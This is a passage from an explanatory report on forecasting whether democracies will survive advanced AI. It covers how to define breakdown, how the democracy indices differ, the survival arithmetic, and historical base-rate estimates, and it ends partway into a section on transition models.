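# Forecasting whether democracies will survive advanced AI

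## What the question asks and what a forecaster needs to know first

Forecasting whether democracies will survive advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how likely they are to break down. Democracies have broken down many times before, but not under these conditions. A forecaster can't answer "Will democracy survive AI?" without first specifying the country, the measure of democracy, the period, and the course that AI takes.

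Whether India counts as a democracy depends on the classification a forecaster uses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public, lists India among today's eight largest democracies. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), a yearly assessment by a research group at the University of Gothenburg, classifies it as an "electoral autocracy". Newsreel Asia (2026) explains that the label means multiparty elections still take place, but freedom of expression, freedom of association and fair competition fall short. By V-Dem's measure, Indian democracy has already ended, so a forecaster who uses that measure can ask whether it will return but not whether it will survive.

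The question has to specify a period, because survival to 2030 is much easier than survival to 2100. It also has to specify an AI scenario. The survey describes a slow scenario, in which AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Its expert respondents thought large democracies were in more danger under the rapid one. If the forecaster picks a measure on which India still counts as a democracy, an answerable question would be roughly "If AI progress to 2030 is rapid, will India stay above a stated threshold on a stated index in every year from 2027 to 2041?"

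### Democracy, backsliding and breakdown

A democracy, for this purpose, is a state with competitive elections, wide suffrage, civil liberties and limits on the executive. Elections are competitive if the government can lose them, and suffrage is wide if nearly all adult citizens may vote. Civil liberties and limits on the executive help keep elections competitive, because a leader who can jail opponents, close newspapers and ignore the courts can hold a vote with little danger of losing office. All four conditions come in degrees, so a forecaster has to set a threshold for what counts as a democracy.

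Democratic survival then means that a country that starts the period as a democracy stays above the line throughout. Breakdown means that it falls below the line and counts as an autocracy. Backsliding is any worsening, whether or not the country crosses the line. The United States has recently had backsliding without breakdown. The V-Dem researchers no longer class it as a liberal democracy, their highest category, and they describe an executive that has severely weakened the checks on its own power. But they still class it as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* notes. According to the same report, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia did cross the line.

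A forecast of "democratic decline" could mean either event, and one is much more common than the other. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group that summarised the V-Dem findings, reports that 44 countries were moving towards autocracy, including some that were already autocracies. Only those three went from democracy to autocracy, while three others (Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria) went the opposite way. The V-Dem researchers warn that their classifications are less certain for countries close to the line between democracy and autocracy.

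Backsliding is still a serious warning. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of what automation may do to democracy, cites a 2021 study by Boese and colleagues in which only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once a slide towards autocracy had begun. That proportion must depend on how the researchers define the start of a slide, since a strict definition leaves out the small declines from which countries recover. Applying the figure to every country whose score has dipped would be a mistake.

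Democracies usually break down by one of two routes. In a coup, soldiers or other insiders seize the state suddenly and illegally. In the slower route, leaders who won an election dismantle the limits on their own power piece by piece, often legally. They may pack a court, rewrite the electoral rules, or buy up or harass the press. Political scientists call this executive aggrandizement. It is one form of executive takeover, which also includes the self-coup, in which an elected leader removes those limits suddenly and illegally. A forecaster can give a coup a date that nearly everyone accepts, but two careful observers can disagree by several years about when gradual dismantling ended a democracy.

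### The arithmetic of survival

Most of the calculations rest on the annual risk, which is the probability that a democracy that has survived so far breaks down in the next year. Statisticians call it the hazard and write it h. A democracy gets through one year with probability 1 - h. To get through two it must survive the first and then the second, so the probabilities multiply, and if h stays constant:

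survival over t years = (1 - h)^t ≈ exp(-ht)

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 1 - h is close to -h when h is small. For an annual risk of 1 percent over 15 years, the exact formula gives 0.99^15 = 0.860 and the approximation gives exp(-0.15) = 0.861, so the democracy has about an 86 percent chance of surviving and a 14 percent chance of breaking down.

| Annual risk | Survival over 5 years | Over 15 years | Over 100 years |
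|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 93% | 61% |
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 37% |
| 2% | 90% | 74% | 13% |
| 5% | 77% | 46% | under 1% |

Small differences in annual risk become large over time. No one could tell a 1 percent annual risk of democratic breakdown from a 2 percent risk by watching one country for one year, but over 15 years the first gives a 14 percent chance of breakdown and the second a 26 percent chance.

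The annual risk can change over time, and the case for worrying about AI is largely that it will. The forecaster then multiplies the survival probabilities for each year. If the risk is 1 percent for five years and then, because of AI, 3 percent for the next ten, the probability of surviving all fifteen years is 0.99^5 × 0.97^10, or about 70 percent. If the risk instead tripled only for the last two of the fifteen years, the probability would be about 83 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the timing of a change matters as well as its size.

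The forecast also depends on how many countries it covers. Suppose eight democracies each have a 1 percent annual risk of breakdown. If their risks are independent, the chance that all eight survive 15 years is 0.99^120, or about 30 percent, so at least one breakdown is more likely than not even though each country is fairly safe. Independence is doubtful here because advanced AI would probably reach all eight within a few years, so their failures might be correlated. If each country's risk stays the same, correlation raises both the chance that none fails and the chance that several do.

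### Base rates, conditional forecasts and calibration

The base rate is how often breakdown has happened in comparable past cases. Calculating it requires the number of breakdowns and the number of chances for one to happen, which researchers usually measure in democracy-years (one democracy observed for one year). Boese and colleagues counted 36 democracies that broke down, but that count alone is not enough to calculate the risk. The rate would be 1 percent a year if there were 36 breakdowns in 3,600 democracy-years, and 2 percent if there were 36 in 1,800.

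A conditional forecast is a probability given that something else happens, such as rapid AI progress by 2030. Conditional forecasts let people who disagree about AI find out whether they also disagree about politics. To get an overall probability, the forecaster multiplies each conditional forecast by the probability of its scenario and adds the results. If rapid progress has a 25 percent chance and slow progress a 75 percent chance, and breakdown has a 30 percent chance under rapid progress and a 14 percent chance under slow, the overall probability of breakdown is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 14, or 18 percent. Some of the gap between the two conditional forecasts could come from causes other than AI, since a world with rapid progress might also have more concentrated wealth or a sharper contest between the great powers.

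Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 14 in 100 of the events they give a 14 percent chance will happen. A single outcome is little evidence of calibration. If India is still a democracy in 2041, that would be consistent with a forecast of 60 percent or 95 percent. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are no fifteen-year forecasts about advanced AI and democracy with known outcomes yet.

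### Where the question came from

Political scientists were studying why democracies arise and fail long before anyone connected the subject with AI, and much of their work concerns economic conditions. Carles Boix, whom von Knebel quotes, wrote in 2003 that no empirical generalization in comparative politics was stronger than the link between democracy and economic development. Scholars still argue about which causes which.

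If economic conditions helped to produce democracy, a technology that changes them might undo it. Garfinkel (2021) made this argument in *Is democracy a fad?*. Automation could make human labour worthless, and elites would then have less reason to share power with people whose work they no longer needed. He thought dictatorship was more likely than not to become the usual form of government again. He was looking centuries ahead, so his view is compatible with little concern about the near term. At a constant risk of 1 percent a year, a democracy has about an 86 percent chance of lasting fifteen years without a break, but only a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred.

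A few months later, Boix took up AI himself in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021). He expected that AI might widen inequality and raise social tension in advanced democracies, but added that faster growth and the capacity of democratic governments to respond could offset the harm. Von Knebel's more recent review is more pessimistic, and ranks the automation of labour and rising inequality as the main threats, with automated armies and easier repression as secondary ones. These arguments mostly concern whether AI would help or harm democracy, but a forecaster also needs to know how large the effect would be and how soon it would come.

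In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of forecasters to estimate how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, both in general and if AI progress was rapid.

### Why the next fifteen years

AI can change much more in fifteen years than political systems usually do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same work takes people. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to a secondhand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length would double ten times in three years, increasing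 about a thousandfold.

Earlier in the same month, METR reported on whether AI was speeding up its own development. Scores for models made by Anthropic, a leading AI company, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

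Figures from ordinary work inside the companies are more modest. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that AI agents at OpenAI, another leading developer, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate doubled within a year, but the agents still failed more than half of these tasks, which are far shorter than a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from this kind of evidence that forecasts built on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. METR's own update lends him some support, since its staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows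 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Together, the two sets of figures make it hard to either rule out or assume rapid AI progress within the fifteen years, though neither measures anything political. A forecaster therefore needs one estimate of whether democracies will survive if progress is rapid and another if it is not.

### The order of work

A forecaster first defines the end of a democracy precisely enough that political opponents would agree on whether it had happened. The forecaster then estimates the annual risk from history, leaving AI aside. This base rate comes early because a vivid account of how AI could end democracy is easy to write, and the forecaster needs something to weigh it against.

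Next the forecaster decides whether AI multiplies the existing risk, creates a separate one, or makes a lost democracy harder to recover, and assigns a value to each mechanism. Some values can be based on experiments or historical cases, but the forecaster should label the rest as judgments. The forecaster then combines the parts into one probability, with a range around it, and checks the result against published forecasts and against how well similar methods have predicted breakdowns.

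## How to define democratic survival so that a forecast can be scored

Forecasters who disagree about whether a democracy will survive can both later claim to have been right unless they agree beforehand on the unit, the measure, the threshold, the period, how to treat a temporary loss of democracy, and what to do if the measure or the state ceases to exist. Each choice affects the probability, and a small change in wording can halve it.

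### One country, many states or many people

A forecast about one country is the easiest to score, because the outcome is a yes or a no. The forecaster can also use detailed knowledge of that country's courts, parties and army. But a single country gives only one outcome by which to judge the forecaster, so a set of countries, such as the ten largest economies in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, is a better test. The forecaster then has to specify whether the forecast is the chance that at least one country will stop being a democracy or the expected number that will.

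A forecaster can also predict the share of the world's states that are democracies, or the share of people who live in them. At the end of 2025, the V-Dem Institute counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. That made 49 percent of states democracies, but only 26 percent of people lived in one. V-Dem's researchers put more weight on population because democracy is rule by the people and, they argue, progress in the Seychelles does not make up for decline in India. But a few countries dominate the population figure. India has roughly 18 percent of the world's people, so if V-Dem reclassified it as a democracy, the share of people living in democracies would rise to about 44 percent.

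Neither share measures survival directly. If three democracies break down while three autocracies become democratic, the share of states that are democracies stays the same. A named country, or a fixed list of countries, is a better unit for measuring survival.

### Where four indices draw the line

V-Dem relies on experts who know each country well. Usually five to ten of them answer each question, often on a scale from 0 to 4, according to *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024), which criticises expert-based measures. A statistical model then adjusts for some experts being harsher than others, and the V-Dem team combines the results into indices from 0 to 1.

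V-Dem's Regimes of the World classification has four classes. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy, such as India, has them but does not meet the standards of an electoral democracy. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections, wide suffrage, and freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. The line between autocracy and democracy runs between the two electoral classes. Lührmann and colleagues, who published the classification in 2018, set it at 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index and also required minimum scores for fair and multiparty elections.

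The V-Dem Institute places 21 countries in a "grey zone", so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side. The true number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Zambia, Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria, which all crossed the line in 2025, are in the grey zone. A forecaster could count a democracy as having broken down only when it becomes an autocracy outside the grey zone, but would then record a gradual breakdown later, or miss one that stalled near the line.

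In-house analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) scored 167 countries and territories for the *Democracy Index 2025*. They gave each a score from 0 to 10 on elections and pluralism, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture, and civil liberties. The overall score is the average of the five. Countries above 8 are "full democracies", those above 6 and up to 8 are "flawed democracies", those above 4 and up to 6 are "hybrid regimes", and those at 4 or below are "authoritarian".

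A country has to decline a long way to reach 4.0. In Georgia, the ruling party is prosecuting opposition leaders and trying to ban or restrict opposition parties, and V-Dem classes the country as an autocracy. But EIU gave Georgia 4.36, which still makes it a hybrid regime. The United States lost 0.2 points in 2025, and at that rate it would take about 18 more years to reach 4.0. Defining the end of democracy as a score of 4.0 therefore makes it a much rarer event than defining it as 6.0.

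Two older indices, Polity and Freedom House, are common in historical research. *Multiple Measurements, Elusive Agreement, and Unstable Outcomes* (Lueders and Lust, 2017) describes both. Polity scores run from -10 to +10 and reflect how leaders gain office, how freely people can take part in politics, and what constrains the chief executive. Researchers commonly count a country as a democracy if it scores +6 or higher. Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties each from 1 (best) to 7, and calls a country "free" if the two ratings average 2.5 or lower.

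Neither Polity nor Freedom House is a good choice for a question about 2041. The Polity data that Little and Meng used stop in 2018. Freedom House still publishes, but its middle category, "partly free", covers averages from 3 to 5, and Lueders and Lust point out that most regime changes happen in that range. Freedom House moved Hungary from "free" to "partly free" in its 2019 edition. The downgrade was a clear warning, but it does not settle whether Hungarian democracy had ended.

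### The same country on different indices

The latest V-Dem and EIU editions both cover 2025. They agree that the United States is a democracy and disagree about several other countries.

| Country | V-Dem class for 2025 | EIU class for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy | Flawed democracy (7.65) |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | Flawed democracy |
| India | Electoral autocracy | Flawed democracy (6.96) |
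| Albania | Electoral autocracy (grey zone) | Flawed democracy |
| Nepal | Electoral democracy | Hybrid regime |

EIU classed Hungary as a flawed democracy in its 2024 index, and Hungary was not among the seven countries whose class changed in 2025. Both organisations rated Hungary before its April 2026 election, so their next editions may rate it differently. EIU is not always the more lenient of the two, since it rated Nepal more strictly.

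Even where indices put a country in the same class, they differ on how far it has declined. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which adds checks on the executive to the electoral measure, the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Its rank dropped from 20th to 51st within a year. EIU ranks it 34th, and EIU's analysts credit the courts with limiting the damage. If survival meant remaining a liberal democracy on V-Dem's measure, American democracy would already have failed.

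The two organisations also describe the world differently. The V-Dem Institute reports a continuing decline, with democracy for the average person back at its 1978 level. EIU reports that democracy has stabilised after eight years of decline, since almost three-quarters of countries held steady or improved in 2025. Part of this difference comes from what they compare. EIU compares each year with the one before and counts each country equally, whereas V-Dem emphasises population size and multi-year declines. V-Dem's measure of democracy has fallen 10 percent from its peak when averaged by country and 30 percent when weighted by population. The disagreement over India and Hungary is harder to explain this way, because it concerns the same countries in the same year.

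Lueders and Lust compared thirteen datasets and found that they largely agreed on how democratic countries were, with an average correlation of about 0.85, but agreed much less on when democracies had broken down, with an average of 0.44. At least one dataset recorded a breakdown in 352 cases, but all the available datasets agreed in only 20. The number of breakdowns after the Second World War ranged from 49 to 109, partly because the datasets covered different years. In a 2023 talk reported in Stanford's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman noted that V-Dem and Freedom House had downgraded different countries. A forecaster should therefore take the base rate from the measure used to score the forecast. Otherwise the mismatch alone could make the forecast wrong by a factor of two, even before accounting for AI.

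### The dispute over expert judgment

Little and Meng suspect that part of the reported decline comes from changes in the experts rather than in the world. V-Dem's model corrects for an expert who is always harsh, but it assumes each expert's standards stay the same over time. If heavy news coverage of democratic decline made all the experts harsher at once, scores would fall even if no country had changed. In Little and Meng's formal model, the change in the average score equals the real change plus the change in this shared bias, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the change is real.

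Little and Meng turned to indicators that need little judgment. Ruling parties had lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares had, if anything, fallen. In the data they used from Versteeg and colleagues (2020), leaders reached a term limit in 234 cases from 2000 to 2018 and made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 of them, with no clear trend over time. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were murdered. Little and Meng's index combining their main indicators generally kept rising after 2000, while the expert-based indices declined modestly.

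This is good evidence that the cruder forms of backsliding have not become more common, but weaker evidence about subtler forms, because most of the indicators concern elections and formal rules. A leader can pressure judges or broadcasters for years without changing those indicators. Little and Meng accept that they cannot rule out subtler backsliding, but they argue that anyone who claims a major decline has to provide the evidence. Their index fell from about 2018 when they weighted it by population, although that result depended heavily on India and China.

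Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, several of whom help to run V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They dispute Little and Meng's conclusion and also their data, which they say has gaps, and they see problems with using the index to judge individual countries. They also defend the experts by checking whether later editions of V-Dem's data score the same past years more pessimistically. That check would not reveal experts who apply a harsher standard only to recent years.

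Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) by using observable facts to predict the scores in three prominent indices. The predicted scores did show backsliding, but it began later and was milder than in some of the original indices. On average, democracy had either not changed or declined modestly. Gerring and his co-author Pemstein also signed the reply to Little and Meng, so hostility to V-Dem is unlikely to explain the result.

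Most of this dispute is about global averages, so it matters less for a question about one country. Little and Meng warn against using their index to score individual countries, and they believe that Hungary and Venezuela have backslid. In their reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they add that everyone in the debate agrees that democracy is breaking down in at least some places. But experts' standards could still shift during the forecast period. AI could cause such a shift, since experts who read for ten years that AI is destroying democracy might judge the same election more severely in 2040 than in 2026. Anyone who uses V-Dem to decide the outcome is forecasting V-Dem's judgments, and should allow for the possibility that its experts' standards will change.

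### Elections that continue without deciding much

Suppose that in 2035 a country still holds fair elections and governments still lose them, but ministers approve whatever an AI system recommends, and the company that owns the system controls the recommendations. Citizens would have lost control of their government without a coup or a rigged vote. Some writers call this gradual disempowerment when it happens slowly.

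The country would not meet the V-Dem Institute's definition of electoral democracy, which requires elected officials to hold power in practice, but it could still score high on V-Dem's electoral index. The index measures the quality of elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression, the media and association, all of which could stay the same. Other V-Dem indicators might fall, such as whether the legislature investigates the executive, or whether the government consults widely and gives reasons for its decisions. These indicators do not affect the line between democracy and autocracy, so even if the country dropped from liberal to electoral democracy, a forecaster would still have to count its democracy as having survived. The media scores would give a warning only if the company also restricted what people could read and hear.

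The United States showed a similar pattern in 2025, for reasons other than AI. Its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in one year, while its electoral scores stayed stable. V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so those scores still reflected the 2024 election.

EIU comes closer to measuring the problem, because its category for the functioning of government covers whether elected representatives determine policy. The American score in this category fell from 6.43 to 5.71 in 2025. EIU's analysts objected, among other things, that an unelected official had directed much of the cutting of federal agencies. But this category makes up only a fifth of the total score. If the American score in it fell to zero and the other four stayed the same, the United States would score 6.51 overall and still be classed as a flawed democracy.

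The objective indicators that Little and Meng prefer would be least useful if a company controlled the government's decisions through its AI system. Electoral turnover is central to their approach because leaders who want to keep power have to avoid losing elections, but the company could keep control even if incumbents lost.

Experts might also fail to notice a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems, because there would be no equivalent of a coup to draw their attention. Lueders and Lust found that for breakdowns from 1950 to 2010, agreement between datasets averaged 50 percent when there had been a coup and 18 percent when there had not.

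A forecaster who wants to include this outcome needs a second question. EIU's score for the functioning of government could serve as a rough proxy, although the American decline shows that it can fall for other reasons. Researchers could instead record events, such as a legislature losing the ability to overrule an automated decision. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Democratic Erosion, 2025) describes event data as well suited to showing this kind of detail but hard to combine into comparisons between countries. A panel appointed in advance could measure this outcome more directly by judging each year whether elected officials could still reverse a major decision made by an AI system or its owner, though it would have the usual weaknesses of expert judgment.

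### Period, temporary loss and missing sources

A long period gives AI time to have an effect but delays the score. The V-Dem Institute published its ratings for 2025 in March 2026, so on the same schedule a question that ends in 2041 would not have a final answer until March 2042. To get an earlier result, forecasters can also ask the same question about 2027 to 2029. Election dates matter too, because V-Dem's experts reassess elections only when they take place. A period that ends in 2041 includes the American presidential election of 2040, while the final ratings for one that ends in 2039 would rely on the presidential election of 2036 and the congressional elections of 2038.

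Some countries lose democracy only briefly. Mauritius became a grey-zone autocracy in 2023, changed its government at the 2024 election, and was a democracy again by 2025. If one year below the line is enough, Mauritius counts as a breakdown. That rule fits the survival formula, which ends at the first breakdown, and forecasters don't have to guess how long an autocracy will last. But a measurement error near the line can decide the result. V-Dem's researchers use a stricter rule in their separate analysis of regime change, where a breakdown counts only once the country has held a national election as an autocracy. Under that rule, Zambia's return to autocracy in 2025 does not yet count. Requiring two consecutive years below the line would be a simpler compromise.

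The forecaster also has to specify which edition counts, because V-Dem's researchers recalculate the scores for every past year when they publish new data. A country classified as a democracy for 2030 in the 2031 edition could be reclassified as an autocracy for that year in the 2035 edition. Later editions draw on more experts, but the first edition to cover 2030 gives an answer that won't change.

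Polity has stopped publishing updates, and other sources could also stop before a long forecast ends. The Regimes of the World classification is less secure than V-Dem's main indices because V-Dem's steering committee has not officially endorsed it. The forecaster therefore needs a backup source with a similar threshold. On the EIU index, that threshold is closer to 6.0 than to 4.0, although India and Hungary show that even 6.0 is an imperfect match.

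States can also end, through conquest, union or collapse. Voiding the question in every such case would bias the forecast. If AI helped one country conquer another, or caused a disaster that stopped anyone from publishing an index, voiding the question would leave out some of the worst outcomes. The rules should void a question only for reasons that have little to do with whether democracy survived.

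### A complete question

For the United States, the question could be "Will V-Dem class the United States as an electoral or closed autocracy for any year from 2027 to 2041?" It would need rules like these:

1. The question is void if V-Dem classes the United States as an autocracy for 2026, because there would be no democracy left to survive.
2. For each year, the Regimes of the World class in the first edition to cover that year decides the outcome. Later revisions do not count, and a grey-zone autocracy counts as an autocracy.
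3. One year as an autocracy is enough for a "yes", even if democracy returns.
4. If V-Dem publishes its scores without the classification, the organiser works out the class from the last published thresholds.
5. If V-Dem publishes neither for a given year within 24 months of its end, an EIU score of 6.0 or below for that year counts as autocracy.
6. If both sources are missing, three political scientists, whom the organiser names at the start along with substitutes, apply V-Dem's last published definitions and decide by majority.
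7. If a foreign power takes over the country and ends its elected national government, the answer is "yes". If the country divides or joins another peacefully, the organiser follows the state that contains most of its former population.
8. A war, disaster or government order that interrupts publication does not void the question. The panel decides as soon as it can.

These rules allow the forecast to be scored. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 14 percent would score about 0.02 if the answer was "no" and 0.74 if it was "yes".

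Small changes to the question would change the forecast. If "for any year from 2027 to 2041" became "for 2041", a country that lost democracy in 2030 and regained it in 2036 would count as a "no" instead of a "yes". With an illustrative 1 percent annual risk of breakdown and 10 percent annual chance of recovery, the probability of a "yes" would fall from 14 percent to about 7.5 percent. The gap would shrink if AI made lost democracies harder to recover, because that would raise the probability only for the 2041 version.

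Deleting the words "electoral or" would change the forecast's scope even more. The answer would be "yes" only if V-Dem classed the United States as a closed autocracy, with no multiparty elections for the executive. V-Dem classes Hungary, India, Türkiye, Venezuela and Russia as electoral autocracies. A forecaster who predicted that American democracy would survive would therefore be scored as correct even if the United States became as autocratic as Russia is now.

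## How to estimate the risk before AI is added

After defining the event, the forecaster needs to estimate its annual risk, leaving out any effect of AI. Researchers have used regression on past cases, models of how countries move between political systems, models that separate fragile democracies from secure ones, and comparisons over thousands of years. Their estimates of the 15-year risk for a rich, old democracy such as the United States range from almost nothing to several percent. The estimates differ so much mainly because hardly any democracies of that kind have broken down, so each method has to rely on an assumption where data is missing.

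### Regression on country-years

A regression starts from a table with one row for each country in each year. Each row lists conditions such as the country's income, growth and political history, and whether its democracy broke down that year. The researcher then estimates how the annual risk of breakdown varies with those conditions.

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, counted 39 democratic breakdowns in 1,611 democracy-years across 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990, a risk of 2.4 percent a year. The risk fell steeply as income rose.

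| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Breakdowns | Democracy-years | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 9 | 72 | 12.5% |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 14 | 245 | 5.7% |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 12 | 334 | 3.6% |
| 4,001 to 7,000 | 4 | 341 | 1.2% |
| Over 7,000 | 0 | 619 | 0% |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, with an income of $6,055 per person. Above that level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years without a breakdown. Przeworski and Limongi suggest that fighting for a dictatorship is less worthwhile in a rich country, because extra income matters less to people who already have plenty and the damage takes longer to repair. Democracies also broke down more often after income had shrunk or stagnated (5.2 percent a year) than after it had grown (1.6 percent). But democracies above $7,000 went through a combined 107 years without growth, and none of them fell.

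The pattern has mostly held since then. In *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History*, Przeworski (2021) counted about 1,300 further years of democracy above Argentina's income and only one collapse, in Thailand in 2014. That is a risk of about 0.08 percent a year, but the estimate depends on which collapses count. Przeworski mentions Venezuela as a possible second case, and V-Dem's classification adds Hungary. Counting all three would raise the risk to about 0.23 percent a year.

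In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) predicted democratic breakdown from income, growth and other factors, including how long the country had been democratic, how often its democracy had failed before, whether it had a president, how democratic it and its neighbours already were, and whether democracies or autocracies had recently grown faster. He fitted the same model to several measures of democracy, using between 1,855 and 4,148 country-years for the four that set a basic threshold for democracy or freedom. On the Polity measure, doubling a country's income was associated with a risk about a third lower, and each extra percentage point of growth with a risk about 8 percent lower. Long experience of democracy was also associated with lower risk. Income inequality did not predict breakdown, although some other researchers have found that it does.

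In an earlier article on the political science site Good Authority, Treisman used a similar model to estimate that American democracy had less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of breaking down in 2016. He estimated that the risk was 78 times higher in Germany in 1932, just before Hitler took power, and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972, the year before Pinochet's coup.

Multiplying these gives a risk of about 2.6 percent for Germany and 6.8 percent for Chile. A forecaster using the model in 1932 would have given German democracy a 97 percent chance of surviving the year. The later draft raises Chile's risk to 11 percent, which still leaves survival likely.

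The model may be well calibrated despite these low scores, since perhaps seven in a hundred democracies in Chile's position do fail within a year. But it cannot distinguish those seven from the other 93, because most of its inputs change slowly and none covers a growing extremist party or officers planning a coup. Treisman looked for a measure of political polarization but found none that was reliable over enough countries and years. A warning threshold of 3 percent would have missed Germany, and if the model is well calibrated, 97 of every 100 warnings at exactly that score would be false. A low score for the United States therefore means that the country resembles past survivors in wealth and experience, but it does not rule out signs of an approaching breakdown.

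The estimated risk also depends heavily on the measure. In Treisman's 2021 draft, the annual risk for the United States is 0.04 percent on Polity, 0.07 percent on V-Dem and 0.6 percent on Freedom House, where the event is only a fall from "free" to "partly free". On the Lexical Index, which records whether a country holds competitive elections with universal suffrage, it is 0.00002 percent, or one breakdown in five million years. The highest figure is 30,000 times the lowest. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, but still concludes in the published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), that the American risk is extremely low.

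### How small a risk the data can show

Przeworski has given an even more reassuring figure for the United States. In a September 2020 interview with the *Washington Post*, reprinted in Concilium Civitas' *Profesor Adam Przeworski w "Washington Post" o prezydencie Trumpie* (2020), he put the probability that the government or the opposition would refuse to respect an election result at 1 in 1.8 million. This is a probability per election, not per year, and he based it on how often power had already changed hands peacefully, which in the United States was 22 times. In his essay *The American Exceptionalism*, he wrote that he had "once calculated" it as 1 in 1.6 million. His 2021 paper puts the probability of a constitutional breakdown in 2020 at about 1 in a billion.

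The history behind such figures is short. For the 2021 paper, Przeworski identified 423 spells between 1820 and 2008 in which a country held elections by the rules without interruption. Of these, 214 ended in a breakdown before power had changed hands. Only 18 lasted long enough for power to change hands more than six times, and none of those broke down. That is encouraging, but if each such spell had a 15 percent chance of breaking down, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that all 18 survived.

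The one-in-a-billion figure can only come from the shape of the curve that Przeworski fitted to the data. His probit model adds up a country's characteristics into a score and uses the bell curve to convert that score into a probability. Far out in the tail, a small change in the score changes the probability by a large factor. Moving from 4.9 to 6.0 standard deviations lowers it from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in a billion. Researchers can't use observed breakdowns to check whether the curve has the right shape that far out.

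A simpler calculation shows how much a clean record can prove. If the annual risk is p and each year is independent, the chance of seeing no breakdowns in n country-years is (1 - p)^n. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If there have been no failures in 1,500 country-years, the annual risk p could still be as high as 3/1,500, or 0.2 percent, which is 3 percent over 15 years. For the 736 years in Przeworski and Limongi's data, the upper limit is 0.4 percent a year. To show that the risk is below 1 in 1.8 million per election, a researcher would need about 5.4 million elections without a failure.

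Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog post responding to the 1 in 1.8 million figure, applied this reasoning to democracies at least 50 years old. They had survived 1,076 country-years without a failure, which on a slightly stricter standard is consistent with a risk of up to 0.34 percent a year. That limit is too low if the years are not independent. The same president usually governs for four years or more, and a recession can hit many countries at once, so 1,076 country-years contain much less information than 1,076 separate trials. The post's guess is between 0.2 and 1 percent a year. Choosing a figure within that range is a judgment, since no one knows how many independent trials the record amounts to.

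The forecaster also has to allow for the model being wrong. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in Treisman's Polity figure of 0.04 percent, and gives a 10 percent chance to some overlooked condition that makes the true risk 2 percent. The average is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 2, or about 0.24 percent, which is about six times the model's figure. Almost all of that comes from the unlikely alternative, because when the modeled risk is this low, even a small doubt about the model can account for most of the estimate.

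Events in the United States in 2020 give some reason to doubt estimates based on the historical record. The Polity team classed the country as no longer a democracy that year, but Treisman argues that this was inconsistent with the team's own rules, and the country still counted as a democracy on most other measures. Przeworski did not think American democracy had collapsed either, but he considered the election an anomaly because a losing president had never before refused to concede amid violence in such a rich and experienced democracy. He thought polarization might be the condition missing from his model. Losing parties accept defeat when they can live with the other side governing for a few years, and the model had no information about whether they could. He left open whether 2020 was a one-off or a sign that the old patterns no longer hold.

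### Transition models

A transition model does not try to explain breakdowns. It records how often countries have moved from one level of democracy to another and assumes that they will go on moving at the same rates. The rates form a transition matrix, with a row for the country's level this year and a column for its level next year. A small matrix with invented numbers might look like this:

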